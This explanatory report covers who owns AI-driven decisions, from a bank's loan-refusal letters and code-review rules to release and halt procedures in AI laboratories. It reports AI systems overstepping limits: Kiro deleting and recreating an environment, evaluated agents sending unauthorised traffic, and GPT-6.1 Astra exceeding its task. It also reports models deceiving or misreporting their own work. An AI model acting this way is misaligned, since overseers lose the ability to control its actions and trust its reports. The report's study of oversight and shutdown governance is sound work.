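Companies have no standard procedure for naming a decision owner and an outcome owner. The steps below combine practices that companies mostly use separately, and nobody has tested them together. Software teams come closest to following these steps because their tools already record who asked for a change and who approved it. Other companies can copy much of this record-keeping, but owners have to supply their own reasons.

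### Eight steps, starting before the first output

Someone senior has to run the process. AI Forum New Zealand's *Establish AI Governance Ownership & Responsibilities* suggests starting with one senior leader, who then sets up a working group from departments such as legal, security and procurement. At the bank, the work might go like this:

1. *List the uses.* Each department lists what its AI systems produce and who acts on it. People forget some uses and hide others, so the bank compares the lists with its software invoices. Refusal letters need owners, and meeting summaries don't. Agents that keep running also go in a register with an expiry date.
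2. *Propose two people.* The bank proposes Joan Tully as decision owner for refusals and Peter Haas as outcome owner, each with a named deputy for holidays and sick leave. If one person could safely hold both roles, the bank would enter that name twice, so that nobody mistakes the second role for a gap.
3. *Ask them to accept.* Each replies in writing and may refuse or set conditions. Tully might accept on condition that she gets no more than 40 refusals a day. A manager who later gives her 120 has then broken a written agreement. If she doesn't reply, the bank has no decision owner.
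4. *Test their authority.* Tully halts a batch of dummy letters, and a colleague checks that none goes out. Haas tests his power to suspend refusals in the same way.
5. *Record the decision before use.* The mailing software holds each letter until Tully has entered a decision and a reason.
6. *Hand over.* When the letter goes out, Haas receives the record with a note of anything he should watch for.
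7. *Review.* Once a month, the two compare Tully's reasons with complaints, reversed decisions and the refusal figures. They also do this whenever the model, the workload or the kind of applicant changes.
8. *Reassign.* When the personnel department learns that an owner is leaving or changing jobs, it asks for a successor. The successor reads the open cases and accepts before the owner's last day. If nobody accepts, the bank pauses the letters. Tully's name stays on the decisions she made.

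With class ownership, the bank goes through the first four steps once for each class of letter and records a decision to let that class run within its limits.

A company in a hurry will probably skip steps 3 and 4, because it can fill in a form without them. Step 4 matters because a refusal may have no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the action. An effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to something that blocks the action. If Tully marks a draft "do not send" but the mailing software never checks that field, the software can still send the draft.

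### A filled-in record

By the end of June, the ownership record for the plumber's letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Letter refusing an £18,000 van loan | Software |
| Decision owner | Joan Tully, senior credit officer; accepted 2 February | Software |
| Outcome owner | Peter Haas, head of customer lending; accepted 2 February | Software |
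| System | Versions of the model and prompt; link to the log | Software |
| Evidence | Application file, draft and lending rules; Tully opened the invoices at 10:41 | Software |
| Known faults | None on the bank's list on 3 March | Software |
| Objections | None; Tully asked the colleague who prepared the file | Tully |
| Decision | Refuse | Tully |
| Reasons | "Repayments too high for his income. I checked the debts and missed payments. I relied on the system's income figure." | Tully |
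| Times | Decided 3 March, 10:52; sent 10:53 | Software |
| Handover | "Watch for complaints about how we work out income." | Tully |
| What happened | 12 May: complaint. 17 June: Haas's team finds the income figure wrong. 24 June: a second officer approves the loan; compensation still open | Software logs the complaint; Haas adds the rest |

Software can fill in seven of the twelve fields and part of the last. Tully can complete the rest in a minute or two, and an inquiry will need those entries most. An auditor who saw only the log might conclude that she had checked the plumber's income, since she opened his invoices, but her note shows that she hadn't. In June, Haas can also start from her note and search for every other refusal in which an officer relied on the same figure.

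Some of the evidence may be outside the bank. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. If the vendor runs the model, the bank should agree before the first letter how long the vendor will keep each version and its logs, and how quickly Haas can get them.

### Which executive is accountable?

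Naming Tully and Haas leaves open who answers for the bank's use of AI as a whole. Engel and Duske (2025) developed a RACI matrix to address this question in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*. They used design science research, in which researchers build a tool for a practical problem and then evaluate it. They drew on earlier literature and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational organisations. The matrix covers governance activities for the whole organisation and for individual AI systems. They mainly conclude that top executives should hold accountability centrally, while people in specialised AI roles throughout the organisation are responsible for the work.

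Nine interviews can show whether the matrix makes sense to people who do the job, but not whether it prevents mistakes. The matrix also assigns responsibility for governance activities, such as setting a policy, not for individual decisions, such as approving the plumber's letter. A bank could make Helen Marsh, its retail director, accountable for AI policy without giving anyone the power to stop a letter.

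Many companies haven't settled on an executive either. IANS, which sells security research, and the recruitment firm Artico Search asked chief information security officers (CISOs) who was accountable for AI governance. Between 15% and 19% said that no single executive was, as Hinton reports in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (2026). That share was similar at small, midsize and large companies, but the usual owner differed:

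| Company revenue | CISOs asked | CISO is accountable | Chief information officer is accountable | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Chief information officer |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

The largest companies gave only 73 answers, so the chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer could easily be chance. The fall in the chief information security officer's share from 26% to 7% is too large to dismiss as chance.

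Executives who are held accountable for AI systems don't always control them. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) describes an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said that others held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports a survey by 8x8, a seller of communications software, in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for an AI agent's errors, even when somebody else had control. Experts interviewed for TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) fear that security chiefs will be blamed in the same way, and want the chiefs' authority to match their accountability.

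*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton study were split over whom to blame. *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can't Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) reports that healthcare leaders were also divided in a survey by ABBYY, which sells document-processing software.

IBM, 8x8 and ABBYY sell products to companies with this problem, so their percentages are only a rough guide. Still, the figures suggest that the accountability-authority asymmetry Lee and colleagues found among bank employees also reaches executives. The figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how many companies name an owner for each kind of output.

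### Builders and users

The consultancy McKinsey draws the line between those who build an AI workflow and those who use it. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes two kinds of accountability:

- *End-user accountability* belongs to the person or team that uses agents in work that people lead. They own the outputs and answer for oversight and compliance.
- *Platform accountability* belongs to those who create, train, tune or coordinate the agents. They answer for accuracy, quality and safeguards.

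In McKinsey's example, an online retailer uses an AI platform to run email campaigns. The marketing managers set the aims and approve the content. A marketing operations specialist tunes the agents, for instance to suit seasonal trends. McKinsey adds that a third person, usually in a central IT department, may build agents or select them from vendors.

This division complements the one between decision owner and outcome owner. Tully is an end user, and the person in the data team who adjusts the drafting system has platform accountability. Haas has no obvious role in it, because McKinsey makes the end user responsible for both the approval and its consequences. The bank could add the data team to its ownership record as a third entry, so that Haas would know whom to call about the invoices.

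McKinsey expects the two lines to merge once agents lead the work. This makes some sense, because there may no longer be a user who sees each output. But the person who sets the safeguards would then also judge whether they work, at a time when fewer people are reading the agents' output. A separate outcome owner would be more useful in agent-led work than in work that people still lead. McKinsey's post is advice from a firm that sells organisation design, and it doesn't compare companies that merged the two lines with companies that kept them apart.

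### Who may approve code that an AI agent wrote?

GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, offers an AI agent called Copilot that writes code on request. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the program. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, an approval from the developer who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer must approve it. GitHub also prevents the agent from approving or merging its own pull request.

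This rule stops Anna from getting code into the program by asking an agent to write it and then approving it as though a colleague had written it. The software is enforcing segregation of duties. If a project doesn't require approvals, the rule has no effect, and Anna may be the only person who looks at the change.

Since September, an administrator can let Copilot's review tool give an approval that counts towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's for code that Copilot also wrote, Anna could merge the payment change without another person approving it. A company should check whether its settings allow that. The administrator who turns the option on has in effect approved a class of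 changes, so the company should name a decision owner for that class.

GitHub's records show who started the work. Copilot appears as the author of each saved change, and the developer who gave it the task appears as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a permanent link from each change to the log of what the agent did. Since June, release notes have credited the developer alongside Copilot, which GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) presents as recognition for their work. None of these records identifies an outcome owner, so the company still needs to name someone in advance to fix the payment page and refund customers if it charges them twice.

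Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sign each change with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding that line because only humans can legally make the certification. It requires the person who submits the code to review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0. The developer who drafted the policy didn't commit to enforcing it.

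Contributors also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line. In July, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model advertises proprietary products and adds little useful information. That may be right for the kernel, where a person has to vouch for every line. But the bank needs the model's version, because a sample of error-free letters from one version is weak evidence that the next version will be accurate.

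Brauner's proposal also illustrates the method. It has his signature, the names of three reviewers, and the signature of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation. Anyone can see years later who vouched for the change and who passed it on.

These rules depend on reviewers having time to read. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. The median developer spent about three hours a week reviewing code. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. Some expected AI to produce far more code than people could comfortably read. One developer doubted that AI should both write and review code, since "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it." These expectations come from volunteers, and the survey ended in November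 2025, before the latest coding agents.

Three hours a week is enough for 12 changes at 15 minutes each. If agents raise the number of changes to 40 a week, each gets four and a half minutes.

GitHub's answer is to add AI reviewers. In a post of 30 November, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, GitHub accepts that people can't read every line of the growing volume of code. Its most thorough service combines eight AI reviewers and finds about 67% of real problems, at a median cost of $7.90. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding a given bug, the figure GitHub uses as an illustration, and they missed bugs independently, all eight together would find

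1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9%.

The measured figure is much lower, probably because the reviewers tend to miss the same bugs and because a final step discards some of their findings. The true figure may be lower still, since GitHub can only count problems that a person or agent has found. A human decision owner who relies on such a review should therefore assume that about a third of the problems remain.

An agent's report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak describes tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

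### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about who was at fault when part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed for 13 hours in December 2025. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cites four people who told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

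Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error". Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a blog post soon afterwards, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

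The Financial Times reported two outages in which AI tools played a central role. Amazon called the claim that the second affected AWS "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December outage, an engineer had more power than Amazon intended. The accounts differ on whether Kiro deserves any of the blame. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing second approval mattered.

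McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the consultancy Gartner, uses RACI to answer that. He considers Kiro "responsible" for the error, because it did the work, and the people who let the change into production "accountable". This rightly makes humans accountable but doesn't identify which ones. "User error" suggests the engineer at the keyboard, although somebody else may have set up the access rights. With named owners, Amazon could have asked the engineer why they let Kiro proceed, the owner of the access settings why they had allowed such broad rights, and the service's outcome owner how they would restore the service and prevent a repeat.

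In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

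Business Insider, relayed by NDTV, described a different rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems would need two people to review each change and would have to document it in an approval tool. Amazon's denial and this report can both be true, because the rule depends on the system and applies whether or not anyone used AI. That is sensible, because reviewers know whether a change affects the checkout but often can't tell how much of it came from AI. NDTV also reports that one of the March outages, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, followed a change that someone had deployed without the formal approval process.

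### Four ways the names become useless

A committee can advise, but it is a poor owner because each member may expect another to act, and the committee may not meet when somebody has to act. If the bank's AI committee owned refusals and met monthly, a fault that appeared the day after a meeting could affect about 800 letters, at 40 a day, before the next meeting. The committee should name one of its members as the owner and give that person the power to stop letters between meetings.

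If three officers share the account "credit desk", the bank can't tell which of them approved the plumber's letter. An agent working under an employee's login causes the same problem, because the log may show the employee's name beside something the agent did. Each person and each agent therefore needs a separate identity, as on GitHub.

Names also go out of date quickly. If a company has 200 owners and 15% of them leave each year, 30 names will be wrong within a year, not counting internal moves. The company can find the leavers by comparing the list of owners with the payroll every month. To find those who have changed jobs internally, it can ask each owner twice a year to confirm that they still have the role and can still stop the output.

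The last failure is recording the approval after the fact. Suppose Tully sends 40 letters in the morning and types all her reasons at five o'clock. She may have forgotten some files by then, and if a customer has already complained, she'll be tempted to write a defence. The timestamps will show the delay if the software sets them and she can't edit them. In an emergency, such as a suspected fraud, she should act first and mark the entry as late.

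People can also rewrite a record that was honest at first. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in Amazon's retail incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the outages. Whatever the reason for the edit, an ownership record should keep the earlier wording, the name of whoever changed it and the date of the change.

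## Who owns release and stop decisions inside AI laboratories?

The bank can name owners for its refusal letters, but a laboratory built the language model that drafts them. Every letter that reaches Joan Tully depends on that laboratory's decisions to train the model, release it and keep it running. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each published a framework for such decisions. The frameworks assign these decisions to job titles, groups of executives or committees, and none names a separate outcome owner for what happens after release.

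A release decision resembles class ownership on a very large scale. Suppose a model misreports its own work in one task out of 2,000, and customers give it 20 million tasks a day. It would produce 10,000 false reports a day. The bank, with about 800 letters a month, would see one every two or three months and probably treat it as an oddity. Only the laboratory sees enough cases to recognise the fault, and only it can correct the model.

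Rosenbacke and colleagues call the release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. If an engineer classes a serious incident as minor in May, the executive who approves the release in September may never hear of it.

### Titles and committees

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, staff report a model's test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model could add to a severe risk, for example by making biological weapons easier to create. If it could, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Employees can ask for a summary of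 the results and the group's recommendation, so they might notice if the leadership overrules the group.

| Laboratory | Who recommends | Who approves a release | Who can stop | Person, title or committee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Leadership; during training, also the safety, security and research teams | Committee, then executives as a group |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two | Titles |
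| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | The same bodies, by withholding approval | Committees |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives, by withholding approval | Titles |

The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft follow their 2025 editions. Laboratories revise these documents often, so some roles may have moved since.

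*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability among the elements these policies share. Accountability there means internal and external oversight that encourages a company to carry out its policy, which is different from having a decision owner. A company could follow every step of its policy and still have nobody who can explain why a bad release seemed sound.

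A job title is more useful than a committee because outsiders can usually find out who holds it, but titles can become unclear too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, includes the head of preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so outsiders had two incompatible accounts of who was assessing severe risks that summer.

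The same framework describes most of an outcome owner's work but doesn't assign it to anyone in particular. Response teams investigate incidents after release, contain them and look for the cause. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. Two companies are legally responsible, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

The framework requires OpenAI to record why it accepts a model's remaining risks and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If it accepted a risk because outsiders had no practical way around a safeguard, for instance, it should reconsider that decision when someone publishes one. Somebody has to watch for these conditions, which would suit an outcome owner well, and a laboratory could easily name one for each.

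### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI comes closer to naming an outcome owner for training. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI training.

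According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, such as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The senior manager in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both should count in that manager's performance review.

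This largely follows Fama and Jensen's division, since the person who proposes and carries out the run can't approve it alone. It also gives incidents an owner before they happen. But the manager who has to respond to an incident may also get a worse appraisal because of it. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to call incidents minor by letting someone else classify them.

Giving each reviewer a veto blocks more unsafe runs than a vote would, but it also blocks more safe ones. In an invented example, three reviewers judge independently, and each would refuse 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones.

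| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Any of three can veto | 1 − 0.4³ = 94% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% |
| Two of three must object | 65% | 3% |

A laboratory that fears an irreversible accident more than a delay should prefer the veto. The benefit of the veto will be smaller in practice, because all three reviewers read the same safety case, written by staff who report to the manager who wants the run to go ahead.

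OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that training takes place without internet access and that monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. Speed also matters once a run has started. For research jobs in general, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

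The order usually takes much longer than the halt. OpenAI described its alert procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August:

1. Monitoring software notices something worrying, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
2. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams.
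3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The whole sequence, including a 35-second halt at the end, could take just over an hour even if everyone met their targets. The halt would take up only about 1% of that time, so a faster switch would make little difference. Having a person on duty who could order a halt in five minutes would save most of the second half-hour.

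The procedure also alerts three teams at once, so each may assume another will respond. Under the September guidelines, the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This only partly fixes the problem, because someone can acknowledge an alert and then do nothing. The rota should show which one person has to decide, although all three teams should still be able to stop the run.

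### Who decides to carry on?

Continuing an activity is also a decision, though it rarely looks like one. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN panel's brief, report that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing, but the agents were misusing it again within days of the evaluations restarting.

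At least two decisions needed an owner: letting the evaluations continue after the first signs in May, and restarting them after the repair. The account mentions engineers and an audit but doesn't identify who made either decision. Naming an owner wouldn't have explained the traffic to the engineers, but it would have required one person to write down in May why it was safe to continue and given that person a reason to ask about the traffic before July.

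In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The announcement lists "OpenAI" as its author and attributes every decision to "we", so the public cannot tell from it whom to ask if the company resumes training too early.

### Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to its authorised task and how it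 reported its own actions.

Jain explained the decision publicly, but she may not have made it. If OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards too weak and the leadership accepted that finding. The case still shows that a laboratory can refuse to release a nearly finished product and explain why. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a fairly easy standard to understand, though it would be a poor one if the predecessor were unsafe.

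Because the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was refused, nobody will ever know how much harm the model would have done, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Outsiders can judge the refusal only by its evidence and reasoning, so it is important for OpenAI to keep a full record of refusals as well as approvals.

Refusing a release also leaves some decisions open. A laboratory may keep using a shelved model internally, and Jain told reporters that development has to be safe inside the company too. The model may already have written training examples for other models or graded their answers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's September guidelines call for a way to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that the company can remove their effects. Whoever owns the refusal should assign this work to a named person, because customers can't complain about an unreleased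 model.

### A model that accepts being stopped

On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited public comments for six weeks. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. In October, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued that companies should treat a powerful model like an insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

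Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that a model must not resist shutdown, a rule Anthropic also sets for its models. They object that the rule governs the model but leaves open who controls the shutdown switch, who decides to use it, and who is accountable if nobody does, so a model that follows the rule could still be left running.

"An authorised person" could also mean any of 50 engineers. It's sensible to let many people stop a model, because any of them might be the first to notice a fault, but the duty to decide should belong to one person at a time. Rocket launches work roughly this way. Each controller knows which system they must check and says whether they are ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

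### A record with five stages

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for naming owners inside laboratories. They want a named person responsible for every consequential decision and a record written before anyone acts on it. They present the proposal as a start, not a solution, and no laboratory has tested it. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

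The record has five stages. Suppose that a laboratory finds unexplained traffic from three of its 60 test runs, and that Ines Okafor, its head of evaluations, has to decide whether to continue:

| Stage | What the entry might say | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | Network team, 14 May: traffic from three runs, cause unknown | Nothing; the evidence stays with an independent supervisor |
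| Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said | A security engineer: "Stop all 60 until we know the cause" | That someone objected, but not who |
| Who decided | Ines Okafor: "Hold three runs and continue 57, which use separate machines" | Her name, and that she overrode a warning |
| Whether anyone could still stop and undo it | Staff can halt the runs in a minute, but can't recall anything the agents have already sent out | Not required |
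| What happened afterwards | 2 June: two more runs show the same traffic; Okafor halts all 60 | The result |

Okafor completes the first four stages on 14 May. If she withholds anything from the public summary, she has to state why and for how long. The existence of a record can never be kept secret, even when its contents are.

The challenge has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead. The record then shows whether Okafor accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. If she adds the objection afterwards, the record shows that she listened, but not that the engineer could have changed her mind.

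Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a protection for people who object from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Keeping the engineer's name from the public helps a little, but Okafor has to know who objected to reply, and colleagues will probably guess. The main protection therefore has to come from a supervisor who notices if the engineer misses a promotion the following year.

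A serious bad result, or credible signs that the process failed, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would judge the decision, not its outcome. They would ask whether Okafor disclosed the evidence, stated what she was unsure about, answered the warning in writing, and left the critic alone. If she did all four, and her reason about separate machines was sensible on 14 May, she can use her record to defend the decision even though the traffic spread. She does not have that defence if she never answered the engineer.

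The proposal asks a laboratory to support its answer with a date, a number and a stop that people have used or tested. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the proposal asks the laboratory to say so. A count of stops is hard to interpret, since many stops may mean careful supervision or careless preparation. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That count can also be misleading, because a manager could propose something reckless and then "give way" to the plan she wanted all along.

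The record includes what happened afterwards, but it has no separate outcome owner. In Okafor's case, someone else should watch the 57 runs and be able to halt them, because she now has a reason to hope the engineer was wrong.

### What could go wrong with the record

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays its own checkers. The person with the power to stop work wouldn't report to the chief executive. That power would cover a short published list of actions: starting very large training runs, releasing models above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The plan depends heavily on a supervisor who doesn't exist yet.

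They suggest that laboratories begin publishing on their own, before any of this is in place. The laboratory would then hold the evidence and the objectors' names, so the protection would be weakest just when people were deciding whether to trust the scheme. Outside assessors might help. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. A laboratory could also ask such assessors to check whether a manager ignored a warning, although that is a different job.

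Okafor could lose her career over a failure to which hundreds of people contributed. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming an owner is meant to prevent committees from obscuring who made a decision, and that the rest of the record shows who else contributed. They accept that a complex failure can't always be traced to one decision or one person. Their reply would be stronger if the record also had to name the people who set Okafor's deadline.

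A decision owner can choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Judging the process rather than the outcome reduces this temptation but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, doesn't remove it. Outcome bias will make a review after a disaster harsher than the rules intend. Most careless approvals that happen to do no harm won't trigger a review, so the laboratory also needs to inspect some decisions at random to catch them.

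Defensive decisions in a laboratory could also favor either refusal or release. An owner who fears a public inquiry will refuse too often, but one whose colleagues have waited months for a release may find approval easier to defend at work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that if a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They propose publishing a map of who holds each power and who can override it, along with evidence that the stop works. They also want laboratories to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. No fixed ratio between the two is safe. But if training of the next model begins while the last one is still being checked, the owner of the decision to begin is approving it without knowing what the checkers will find. Each laboratory should therefore state beforehand which checks it must finish before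 the next step. The map has a drawback, since it also shows outsiders whom to pressure.

A laboratory that stops alone may lose its lead to its rivals. The *Preparedness Framework* allows for this by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. This decision is consequential and ought to have an owner who can explain how OpenAI confirmed what the rival had done.

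Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that publishing names and records reveals how a laboratory is run without revealing what its models can do, and doesn't require the laboratory to slow down. Binding stops would take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed up. They also expect hospitals and banks to prefer a supplier whose decisions they can defend, but only if those buyers ask. OpenAI says it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such an agreement exists, a decision owner who refuses a release has to defend the refusal to colleagues who can see a competitor releasing its models.
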